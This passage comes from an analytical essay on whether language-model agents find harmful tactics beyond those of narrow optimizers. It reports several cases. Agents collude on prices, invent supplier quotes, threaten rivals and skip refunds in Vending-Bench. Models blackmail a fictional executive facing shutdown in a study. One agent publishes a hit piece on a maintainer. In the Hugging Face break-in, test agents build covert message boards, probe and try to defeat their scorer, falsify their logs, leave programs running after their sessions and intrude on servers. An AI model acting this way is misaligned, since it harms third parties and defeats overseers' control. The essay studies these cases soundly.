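Tran and Yu got more direct evidence by forcing price cuts. In a close copy of Fish and colleagues' setup, GPT-5.2 matched a 10 percent cut in full, whereas a seller interested only in current profit would have cut its price by less. It was the only one of nine prompted pricing agents that punished cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Other models wrote about price wars but never engaged in one. Many of their high prices came from crude rules, such as anchoring on the size of the numbers in the prompt, and the prices shifted when Tran and Yu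 multiplied the currency by ten.

In this market, Q-learners used the textbook strategy more reliably than most of the language models did, even though the models had probably been trained on the textbooks. Fish and colleagues say it is still an open question what in the training data leads a model to avoid price wars.

### The same model under two deployments

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed and changed how it received information and set prices. Price competition is stronger in their main market than in the one above because the products are identical. The cheaper seller gets all 1,000 sales, and sellers with equal prices split them. Each unit costs the seller 0.10, customers will pay up to 0.36, and most sellers choose from 21 evenly spaced prices. Competition should push prices down to 0.126 or less.

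They deployed Gemini 3 Flash in two main ways:

- **Raw history.** Following Fish and colleagues, the model names one price every period after seeing a list of up to 100 past periods, including the rival's prices.
- **Summary.** Every 25 or 50 periods, the model assigns a probability to each of the 21 prices, and a program draws prices from these probabilities until the next decision. The model sees average results for each price it has used and does not see the rival's prices.

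When two raw-history sellers faced each other, prices stayed high and customers kept 15 percent of the available gains from trade. With two summary sellers, prices fell to the competitive range and customers kept 95 percent. The 50-period version used the same profit-oriented instructions as the raw-history version, so their wording does not explain the difference.

The researchers then changed one feature at a time, this time in the market with similar products. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's prices, or replacing the raw history with a summary, roughly halved how far prices were above the competitive level. Doing both lowered prices further. They ran each change only five times, and results varied widely between runs, so the effect sizes are uncertain.

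The models' notes are consistent with this. When the models saw raw histories and rival prices, 96 to 99 percent of their notes discussed the rival. When they saw summaries and rival prices were hidden, 3 to 6 percent did, and the models wrote instead about which price ranges had sold well. Their pretrained knowledge was the same in both conditions, but their knowledge of competitors had little influence when their input gave no sign of what a competitor was doing.

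Hiding a rival's prices does not reliably keep prices down. In one run, Bichler and colleagues paired a raw-history seller with a seller that worked from summaries every period and could not see its rival's prices. The second seller learned from its own sales that high prices still worked, raised its prices after the other seller did, and took 71 percent of the profit in the last 100 periods.

### A simple rule that behaves like the model

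Bichler and colleagues also wrote a short algorithm to imitate the 25-period summary deployment. It treats the 21 prices as an ordered scale and scores each one, in simplified form, as

score = recent profit at this price − penalty for failed sales − penalty for being above the usual price

It converts the scores into probabilities, adds a small chance of trying slightly higher prices, and mixes the result with the prices it has recently used. The fitted penalty for failed sales was close to zero, and the downward drift came almost entirely from caution about higher prices.

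The researchers fitted this rule on some runs and then put it in the model's place in 70 others. The rule's final average price differed from the model's by a mean of 0.020, compared with 0.033 to 0.074 for the alternative rules they tried. It reproduced both the fall to competitive prices and the undercutting of slower programs.

So under this deployment, a language model behaves much like a narrow optimizer with a few adjustable numbers. The rule does not reproduce the model's behavior in the raw-history deployment, where the model held a high price or returned to it after a cut. Bichler and colleagues think that behavior depends on reasoning about how the rival will respond. But narrow programs that use Q-learning can also learn to base their prices on a rival's, so the rule's failure to reproduce the behavior is not yet evidence that language models have a capacity narrow programs cannot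 have.

### What broad knowledge changed

The clearest advantage of the language models is speed. In the market with identical products, standard programs that learn only from their own profits needed between 100,000 and 10 million periods to settle at competitive prices. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) cites a report that the average Amazon price changed every ten minutes in 2018. At that rate, 100,000 periods would take almost two years and 10 million would take 190 years. The 300 periods in which GPT-4 reached high prices would take about two days.

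This speed is profitable against slow learners. Over 2,000 periods, the 25-period summary seller took 71 to 72 percent of the profit against each of four standard programs, mostly by undercutting them while they were still experimenting. The raw-history seller quickly identified a simpler opponent, which raised its price after every sale and lowered it after every failure to sell. The seller matched its price from the third period onward, and both reached the ceiling by period 21.

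But part of the advantage comes from a small piece of knowledge. In a market where the cheapest seller makes every sale, a seller that fails to sell at 0.20 would also have failed at 0.25. Standard learning programs treat the 21 prices as unrelated options, so they have to test each one. A programmer can add this fact in a line of code. Some narrow programs also use the rival's price and the rules of the market to calculate what every other price would have earned. Markets of two such programs became competitive within 10,000 periods. One program of this type took 71 percent of the profit from the raw-history seller over 300 periods by staying one or two steps below that seller's price.

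High prices do not require broad knowledge either. UCB, a standard learning program, chooses the price with the highest average profit so far plus a bonus for prices it has rarely tried, much as AlphaGo's search favors rarely tried moves. After 10 million periods, two copies of UCB were still setting prices 93 percent of the way from cost to the price ceiling. UCB keeps no record of its rival's prices, so it cannot be punishing price cuts. Earlier research attributes the high prices to correlated exploration. If both copies always tried the same price at the same time, the highest price would earn each of them the most, and neither would discover that it could undercut the other.

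This result depends on which programs compete and how many sellers there are. Most of the simple learning programs that Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner tested reached competitive prices, and UCB also did when it faced a different program. With more than three sellers, UCB's effect on prices was much smaller. Language models also vary. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports that four cheap models from different companies captured from none to 79 percent of the possible monopoly gain under identical conditions.

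In one of Tran and Yu's experiments, a narrow optimizer found a strategy that language models missed, reversing the usual comparison. They programmed a rival that undercuts the monopoly price in about half of all periods, but stops for ten periods if its opponent responds with a price far below the competitive level. Such a price war is costly at first but pays off later. Q-learners, which try every price, learned to wage it in 49 of 50 runs. Small language models trained by reinforcement learning never learned it on their own. In each of nine runs, the model tried a price war between 5 and 23 times in about 40,000 responses, too rarely for training to reinforce it. The models learned to match the rival's cuts instead.

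The Q-learners had 30 times as much experience as the language models, and when they had the same amount, only one run in 50 found the strategy. Still, the language models could have learned it. When Tran and Yu replaced one response in ten with a price war and trained the model as if it had chosen that response, all four runs of the main model learned to wage one. The language models' prior had kept them from finding a permitted and profitable strategy. The largest model Tran and Yu trained has 4 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, but untrained models of up to 32 billion parameters also tried the price war at most 1.5 percent of the time.

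These results suggest that language models differ from narrow programs in degree rather than in kind. When sellers could only set prices, language models reached high prices faster and needed no training for each new market. But narrow programs also reached high prices, and more of them enforced those prices with punishments. The comparison cannot show what knowledge adds when sellers can act in other ways. Fish and colleagues note that language models in an experiment by the company Andon Labs colluded through other channels when these were available.

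Economists have studied punishments for price cuts since at least the 1960s, so the means were not unforeseen in general, though an individual merchant could easily fail to foresee them. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT in October 2024 whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, its answer was no. Listing the permitted outputs would not protect customers, because 1.92 is an ordinary price and the harm comes from how each seller responds to the other.

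## Agents that act through people: bargaining, deception and threats

The sellers in the pricing experiments could affect one another only through their prices. A seller with e-mail can also propose a deal, invent a competing offer or make a threat. These are social means, ways of reaching a goal by getting people or other agents to act. Many of the plans in Yudkowsky's examples rely on such means, such as bribing a chess opponent or paying a bystander to throw a punch. In July 2026, real agents recruited one another during the break-in at Hugging Face.

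A plan that works through other people depends on facts about those people. A buyer seeking a discount does better knowing that suppliers dislike losing customers, cannot see what their competitors charge, and often lower their price when shown a lower quote from elsewhere. A narrow optimizer could do without these facts if its score rose with every partly persuasive sentence, but people seldom give that kind of feedback, and they ignore a strange e-mail even if half of it was nearly right.

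### Cicero, a negotiator in a single game

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each controlling a European power of about 1900, compete for territory. Each turn, they negotiate in private and then reveal their orders all at once. Attacks often need another player's support, and players can break their promises. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) at Meta built Cicero, a program that plays the game, and describe it in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning*.

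Cicero tied its messages to its plans in four steps, which it repeated as the conversation went on:

1. **Prediction.** It estimated what each player was likely to do, given the board and the messages so far.
2. **Planning.** It chose orders for itself, and orders for the player it was writing to that would suit both of them.
3. **Writing.** A language model, further trained on the messages from about 40,000 online games, wrote messages to fit those orders.
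4. **Filtering.** Other programs threw out messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or would weaken Cicero's position.

The planning step balanced expected gain against human habit. In simplified form, the probability of giving order *a* was proportional to

τ(*a*) × e^(Q(*a*)/λ)

Here τ(*a*) is the probability that a human would give the order, Q(*a*) is the order's expected value, and λ sets how much human habit counts. Suppose people give a safe order with probability 0.6 and a bold one with probability 0.1, and the orders' expected values are 0.3 and 0.5. If the program chooses only between these two, it picks the bold order 55 percent of the time when λ is 0.1 and 17 percent of the time when λ is 1.

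AlphaZero needed no human games, but Cicero did, and Bakhtin and colleagues explain why. In a game that involves cooperation, a program that practices only against itself may settle on conventions that no human shares, even with infinite computing power. Of the limits on narrow search in the cases so far, this comes closest to one that more search cannot remove. Data can remove it, however, and Cicero learned how people play Diplomacy from records of the game. It still dealt only with the board and the players' conversations.

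Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league against 82 people. It scored more than twice its opponents' average and ranked in the top tenth of players who had played more than one game. Its skill with words may explain only part of this result. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran two dozen further games and found that Cicero won mainly through tactics and was weaker than people at persuasion and deception.

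Meta trained Cicero to write messages that matched its intended moves, to keep it largely honest. But in *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues describe a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England and then promised to protect England. After a ten-minute outage, Cicero told another player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. None of its plans for the game required that excuse, which most likely came from the ordinary human conversation in its training text.

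### Competing shops that can e-mail one another

*Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, describes a much broader task. In a simulation, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine in San Francisco for a year. It searches the internet for suppliers, negotiates with them by e-mail, moves stock, sets prices and handles complaints. Some suppliers try to cheat it. According to its instructions, only its bank balance at the end of the year counts.

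In the Arena version, several models run vending machines at the same location. They can e-mail and trade with one another, but each has its own score. They write under pseudonyms and can report problems to a management address. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) says that every report received the same automatic reply, which promised no action, and that no action followed.

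In July 2026, Andon ran six Arena games with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Opus 5 refused to fix prices, saying this would violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later proposed that the sellers hold their prices at the same level. Antipov (2026) reports in *Заработал больше всех — и тут же начал угрожать конкурентам* that Sol declined and called for Opus 5 to be excluded from the test, after which Opus 5 made threats and offered rewards for joining. But Sol also suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

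Opus 5 broke 11 truces over the six games, usually to win customers with a lower price, while Sol broke two and Kimi one. Opus 5 also tried to become a wholesaler to its rivals and pressure them through the prices it charged. It paid customers a total of $8.54 in refunds, and in one game it reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money because there was no clear penalty. Sol paid $655 in refunds, and TechRepublic notes that it still won.

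The most detailed examples concern suppliers. In a later round of tests, with one model in each simulation, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. The model then told a second supplier that it currently paid $1.00, and the second supplier matched the invented figure. In another run, it multiplied its real costs by about 0.79, presented the results as a former distributor's prices, and described a three-week relationship as having lasted "months". Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up deliberately, which rules out ordinary slips of memory.

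The bluff takes only one sentence, but a system has to combine several facts to arrive at it. The second supplier could not check the first one's prices, had a reason to match them, and would find $1.00 believable. Andon had given the model a goal and an e-mail function, and the model came up with the tactic itself.

### Knowing a tactic and using it

Language models that could all explain what a cartel is differ widely in how often they form one. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion in five Arena games. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude, and GPT-5.5 never did. In a separate set of Andon's business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12.

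Twelve runs per model is a small sample. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many e-mails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to coordinate. Even allowing for that, it wrote about coordination at more than twice Opus 4.8's rate.

In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later considered presenting a price agreement as "market stabilization", so ignorance of the law does not explain its behavior. It often noted in its reasoning that the customers were not real, so it might behave differently in a real shop. It refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon tried to get it to. Andon speculates that the model's limits depend more on how easily someone could detect an act than on how much harm the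 act would do.

Later models changed again. The balances below are averages over six runs per model in the version of the test without competitors.

| Model | Final balance | Price cartels in the Arena | Dealings with suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Not reported | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Took no part | Lied, and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined them in all six games | Invented competing quotes |
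| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Took no part | Lied, and hid duplicate shipments |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Considered and rejected them about 30 times | Invented competing quotes |

Opus 5.5 is the most informative of these. It rejected collusion thirty times, so it had plainly thought of colluding and something else stopped it. But it still invented quotes, so whatever restrained it did not prevent every kind of dishonesty.

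Profit and misconduct may share some causes. Antipov reports that, in Andon's assessment, the skills that helped Claude Opus 4.6 earn more also pushed it towards dishonest decisions. Anthropic then removed some of the training on running a business and resisting dishonest partners, and Opus 4.8 earned less but behaved better. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, earlier models formed cartels, made false refund claims and used supplies to control a rival's prices. Of these, Opus 4.8 only formed cartels, and it did so less often. But GPT-6 Astra had the highest balance in the table and told no lies, so a model evidently doesn't need to be dishonest to do well.

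Tests therefore need to measure separately which tactics an agent can find and which it uses. The number of cartels that form in a test is a poor guide to the tactics a model can find, because a change in training or instructions can lead it to use one it had previously avoided.

### What a channel for messages adds

Vending-Bench cannot isolate the effect of e-mail, because the agents in the Arena always have it. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) compared runs in which language-model sellers could write to one another with runs in which they could not. The sellers traded in a continuous double auction, where buyers post the prices they would pay, sellers post the prices they would accept, and a trade takes place whenever a buyer's price meets a seller's. The sellers colluded more when they could communicate. The amount of collusion also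 depended on the model and on pressures such as oversight or an urgent demand from someone in authority.

The pricing experiments showed that sellers can reach high prices without communicating, but the first to raise its price loses profit until the other follows. In the market that Calvano and colleagues studied, a seller that moves alone from the competitive price to the monopoly price earns about 11.8 per period instead of 22.3, and the other seller may not understand the signal. Proposing the same price by e-mail sacrifices almost no profit and is much less likely to be misunderstood. Such a promise is also easy to break, which may be why so many of the truces in the Arena failed.

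Collusion between language models also carries over to new partners, unlike collusion between pricing programs. A Q-learner's table holds responses to one rival, and Q-learners stop colluding when a new rival arrives. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested language models on a joint task in which two agents check each other's work. The agents cannot satisfy the official rule for checking, and the reward favors acceptance, so they learn to approve unverified work. Cahyono then replaced one of the two agents. Without the reward, the remaining agent still approved unverified work in some cases, but the newcomer never did. With the reward in place, the collusion formed again, even if the newcomer was a different model.

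The agents' habit of colluding depended on their written history. Wiping their memory ended the collusion every time, though a partial memory was often enough to sustain it. Repairing the fault that had made the rule impossible to follow also ended it at once. But agents often continued when Cahyono only told them that the reward had stopped, and a penalty made no significant difference. A good optimizer would have changed its behavior when its incentives changed. These agents seem to have followed precedent instead. That is consistent with having learned from human text, but it is not the flexible pursuit of goals that the argument from broad knowledge describes.

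General knowledge of bargaining also cannot replace information about the people involved. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Agents then traded the books for them. An agent's ranking of two books agreed with its owner's 61 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they had too little information about their owners. When Anthropic reran the market with other models and instructions, the choice of model affected negotiation outcomes more than the instructions did.

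### Threats against a fictional executive

In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether models would use a person's secret against that person. They placed each of 16 models from several developers in a simulated company with access to its e-mail. In the main version, the researchers instructed the model to promote American competitiveness. The e-mails revealed that an executive intended to shut the model down that afternoon and replace it with one that had a different goal, and that the executive was having an affair. Nobody asked the model to act on either fact.

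Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 percent of trials. The rate was 80 percent for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79 percent for DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often misunderstood the scenario, and in an adapted version they used blackmail in 9 percent and 1 percent of trials. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals, the models they tested never used blackmail. Explicit instructions against such behavior lowered the rates but not to zero.

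Lynch and colleagues accept the obvious criticism that the scenario left the models few options. They built it so that the model had to choose between failing and doing harm, and they concede that putting so many important facts next to one another may have invited the model to use them. A reader of detective stories would also recognize the affair as material for blackmail. The models' suspicions matter too, since Claude Opus 4 made threats in 55.1 percent of the trials in which it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5 percent of those in which it stated that it was in a test.

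The experiment is therefore better evidence of the models' willingness to blackmail than of their ingenuity, because the researchers had foreseen blackmail and supplied everything it required. The models still had to work out, without practice, that a married executive would want to hide an affair, that the same person could cancel the shutdown, and that there was time to send a message first. In a case like this, there may be only one chance. A program that learns by trial and error would have to threaten a great many executives to learn which secrets work, but a model that has read novels and court reports can get it right on the first attempt.

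Training can make models much less likely to use such means. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehavior on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though the test put the models in the dilemmas themselves instead of asking them for advice. Documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about AI systems behaving well also helped. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score but made no difference in separate audits. An adviser on ethical dilemmas has to understand blackmail, so this training probably changed how the models acted on their knowledge without removing that knowledge.

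### Real strangers

Simulated suppliers and executives may give in more easily than real ones. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test in which seven leading models were each given $300 and an unlocked computer and told to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 sent so many e-mails that the providers blocked it. It then used a payment company's invoicing service to bill strangers more than $12,000 for work it had never done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 addresses of job seekers from an online forum and sent them so much spam that one recipient complained in public. Between them, the seven agents spent nearly $3,200 and earned nothing. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately, so the test cannot show whether anyone would have paid.

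The switch to invoices is a small example of an agent finding another method when the first is blocked. The agent knew that an invoice is also a message, and that it reaches people through a channel that e-mail filters treat differently. But the plan was poor, and most of the agents chose to wait and spent most of their time asleep. Knowing many social means gives an agent more to try, but not the knowledge of which will work on people who have seen a fraudulent invoice before.

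In February 2026, an AI agent using the account crabby-rathbun offered a small code improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The project had labeled the task as suitable for newcomers. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, judged that an AI had written the code and closed the request. Willison (2026) recounts that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written, which accused Shambaugh of prejudice.

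The post presented the rejection as gatekeeping. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had looked through his past contributions to the project to argue that he was a hypocrite. His account is a better source than some of the press coverage, because Ars Technica later admitted that its story contained quotations from him that an AI had made up.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. According to the operator's description, given in a copy of Shambaugh's later post on Longterm Wiki, the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The isolation protected the operator's personal data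 but not Shambaugh, because the agent could still publish a blog post over the internet. The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

Outsiders cannot check the anonymous operator's story, so it is hard to say how much of this was the agent's own idea. The agent may have been trying to force the project to accept its code, or it may only have produced the sort of angry post that people write after a rejection. Either way, the post was an act of public shaming, which maintainers of well-known projects have reason to expect from people.

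### Old tactics that nobody put on the list

None of these means was new. Buyers made up competing quotes long before computers, and Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890 because firms were already forming cartels. Andon Labs tests for such behavior and states in its description of the Arena that agents may collaborate. Strictly speaking, then, the designers had foreseen most of these means, so the cases are weak support for the claim that broad agents find things nobody has thought of.

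They better support a narrower claim, that a language-model agent can use tactics its designer never listed. A conventional pricing program might have twenty stock messages that it can send to suppliers. It could try each one many times in a simulated year and learn which of them lower its costs. If one of them is "another supplier has offered me less", the program may well learn to send it whether or not it is true. But a designer wrote that message and could have left it out. A language-model agent has no such list, so when its designer gives it e-mail to order sodas, it can also send any bluff, bribe or threat that can be written in an e-mail.

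If the conventional program could type text instead of choosing from a list, it could write the same e-mails as the language model, but it could not have unlimited trials with the same supplier. People remember earlier messages, talk to one another and stop answering, so each attempt changes the conditions for the next. A simulator could reset those conditions, but only if someone built into it how people respond to bluffs and threats, which is knowledge the program was supposed to do without.

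Cicero shows that this knowledge need not be broad. It learned to make and break alliances from the records of one game, and a company with thousands of recorded negotiations could presumably train a narrow program to haggle. The language model's advantage is that it needs no records of the particular task. It can carry a tactic from one human setting to another, such as from a courtroom drama to an office or from a quarrel between programmers to a blog. The first attempt is often clumsy, as when Qwen sent invoices to strangers, but the task's designer does not have to think of the tactic first.

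## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a real company, unlike the simulated suppliers that Andon Labs' agents deceived. Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone on a security exercise in a closed environment, but about 700 of them attacked the company together, though nobody had told them to.

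Two detailed accounts appeared on the same day in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on about 1,300 records of individual agents, including their private reasoning, and on the messages the agents exchanged. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which researches AI safety. The other account is OpenAI's technical report on its own investigation.

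The records were far too long for people to read in six days, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, search and summarize most of them. They warn that it made mistakes and may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) has 898 tasks based on flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The agent receives the program's source code, a description of one flaw and an input that triggers it. To pass, it must submit a secret string, called the flag, which it can read only by running unauthorized code.

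The designers expected agents to take shortcuts, because a program may contain flaws that are easier to exploit than the one the agent is given. They had a second AI agent read the record of each successful attempt and judge whether the first had used the intended flaw. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 of them through the intended flaw.

Some flaws cannot be turned into an attack, and the designers could not always tell which ones. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the tasks, despite many attempts.

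OpenAI ran its agents without direct internet access. Because the agents sometimes needed extra software, OpenAI let them install packages from Artifactory, a package store on its own network. The agents all used the same copy of the store, where users could see each other's activity.

### From package store to message board

OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on July 7. Late the next day, one of them concluded that its task was impossible, because the program discarded whatever the flaw produced. It had noticed that it could create folders in the store, which other agents were also using, so it created a folder whose name was a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages this way. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

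Within the first hour, another agent suggested that the flags followed a predictable formula, and a third later confirmed it. Agents could now work out the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a judge to check how they got the flag, so they began looking for a way around the judge that would work for every task.

The next morning, a new agent started with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the new agent began assigning work to other agents. It told some to try replacing the programs under attack with easier ones and others to study the scorer. Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the records contain small tests of this. While the new agent was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine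 had received work that traced back to it.

Some experiments were likely to ruin the chances of whichever agent ran them. The newcomer appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes pressed them hard to run these experiments. One agent promised to run one and then tried to delay. Another agent urged it to keep its word, saying the result would save hundreds of others, and the first agent appears to have given in.

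Meanwhile, the founder had discovered a restricted dataset on Hugging Face containing another model's attempts at a similar test. On July 10, an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. Early on July 11, the same agent extracted private files from Hugging Face's servers. A second agent reproduced the method and posted it on the board, and that afternoon a third ran its own commands on the servers. Hundreds of agents dropped their other projects to join in. Of 533 agents that had already been on the board for some hours, over 90 percent took part.

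The agents eventually ran commands on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Many agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributes more than 17,000 recorded events to a system of autonomous agents, but the company did not yet know which model had powered them. OpenAI made the connection four days later.

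### What the agents wanted

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that most of them mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of earlier attempts. When the model assigned each agent one main motive, that motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 percent and finding solutions or records for about 30 percent.

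The investigators did not check these labels closely, but their conclusion fits the circumstances better because the agents could already compute their flags and many were certain that no legitimate solution existed. An agent might want the record of an earlier attempt for either reason, which could explain part of the disagreement.

Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this in its reasoning but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so.

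### What the agents had to know

Turning the store into a message board took fairly ordinary knowledge of software. The agent that started it had to realize that a folder name can hold a message and that anyone who lists the folders can read it. It also had to guess that other agents might be working on similar problems and be willing to help. Its first message was so short that an outsider would have struggled to understand it, but other agents seemed to understand such messages immediately, perhaps because they were copies of the same model or similar models and had similar tasks.

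The work on the scorer required knowledge of how people run evaluations. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, and scoring happens afterward, so no agent could watch its own attempt being scored. One agent saw that a program left running could report to the board after the agent that started it had stopped. After many failures, one such program reported the beginning of the command that started the scorer. The agent that left it running could gain nothing from this, so the plan made sense only because others would read the message.

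The same knowledge also misled the agents, because it gave them a strong prior that kept them from trying a plan that would have worked. OpenAI had not included the judge in its version of the test, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had computed. This was the easiest unintended route and had been open since the first night, but the agents spent days looking for a harder one. By July 13 they still had no general way to defeat the check they imagined. A narrow optimizer that could submit flags and see its scores would have found within a few tries that computed flags worked. Each of these agents could submit only once, and its run then ended, so the agents on the board had little chance to find out that they were wrong.

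Choosing Hugging Face as a target required knowing that researchers store datasets and test results there. Breaking in required the kind of security skill that models also use to find software bugs. But the agents often had no clear idea of how the attack would help them. The newcomer that had handed out work on the board's earlier projects hoped Hugging Face's machines might also host the programs that the agents were supposed to attack in ExploitGym. The agents it sent to look found no connection, and the investigators could not find out why some agents believed there was one.

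Agents on the board organized themselves much as human groups do. They claimed ownership of shared resources, asked others to wait, and gave one another a chance to veto risky steps. Two agents seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently. The first agent's mailbox never received a message. The second agent created one because the main list had become too long, and other agents adopted the idea. On July 13, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, agents began to sign important messages cryptographically, and at least 19 of them published keys to verify their signatures.

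The agents sometimes coordinated poorly. One proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another saw a pattern in when the agents' machines had reset and persuaded others to rush their plans before the next wave of resets, which did not come when it predicted. Wijk and colleagues think the agents achieved several things through the board that a single agent could not have, but they find it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

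The agents were also selective about social means. One wanted to e-mail the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It put the idea to the board, but another agent vetoed it as social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people to get around security, and the first agent complied. The agents rejected this approach even though they pressed one another into sacrifices and broke into a company's servers. Claude Opus 5.5 was similarly selective when it rejected price cartels but invented quotes from suppliers.

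### Training as a rival explanation

Pretrained knowledge could account for most of this, but so could what the models learned by trial and error in later training. On May 12, during a training run, an agent that could not get a file it needed left a note in the package store asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents soon found such notes and added their own. OpenAI had not intended this and later found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels.

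Training had also rewarded agents for exploring places they were not supposed to go. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library by testing inputs against a hidden copy. It found a way to reach the hidden copy, submitted it and received the reward. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the internal model and found that this sort of probing had increased during the run. The overall rate of unauthorized communication had stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply.

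On this account, the July agents were repeating what had worked before, like a pricing program that has learned which prices are profitable. This explains well why they turned to the package store and expected to find others there, but it explains the details less well. OpenAI had replaced the store on July 6, which erased the old messages, and had restricted what agents could request from it. The July agents found a new way to post. They developed mailboxes and signatures within five days during a test, when no training was rewarding each improvement. Some of their organizing skill may still have come from training, because OpenAI teaches its leading models to delegate work and exchange information through an official tool. OpenAI believes the improvised channels grew out of that practice.

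Trial and error also can only reinforce behavior that an agent has tried. In Tran and Yu's pricing experiments, small language models never learned a profitable price war on their own because they almost never tried one. An agent had to leave a note for others before training could reward doing so, and a program typing random commands would practically never have written one. Most plausibly, pretrained knowledge made the first notes likely enough to occur, and training then made them common. Researchers could test this by comparing the same model's behavior in the same environment before and after its reinforcement learning.

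In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also found that giving a model the instructions and surrounding software that its customers' agents use could reduce its tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. These changes don't alter the model's pretrained knowledge, so the reduction reflects a difference in how the model uses that knowledge.

### Many agents and a shared store

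The large number of agents may explain some of the ingenuity. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the message board were at most 6 percent of them. If each agent had a one in 10,000 chance of starting a board, the chance that at least one of 30,000 agents would do so is about 95 percent. The others would then only have to find it. Evolutionary algorithms similarly benefit from large numbers of attempts.

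But starting a board was probably not such a rare accident. Other agents in the same test had set one up about five hours earlier by a different method, and the founder of the main board did not know about it. The overall share of 6 percent also includes many agents with solvable tasks, which had less reason to look for help. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so on average an unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as one of the others. Agents were also more likely to participate when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. The share must therefore have been higher among persistent agents with impossible tasks, but OpenAI withheld the figures needed to calculate it.

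A more basic objection is that the agents did not have to break through any barrier to reach one another. Wijk and colleagues point out that Artifactory's makers did not explicitly design it to keep users from communicating. The message board resembles Layzell's evolved circuit, which picked up radio signals from computers in the room, because in both cases the setup allowed more than its designers had realized.

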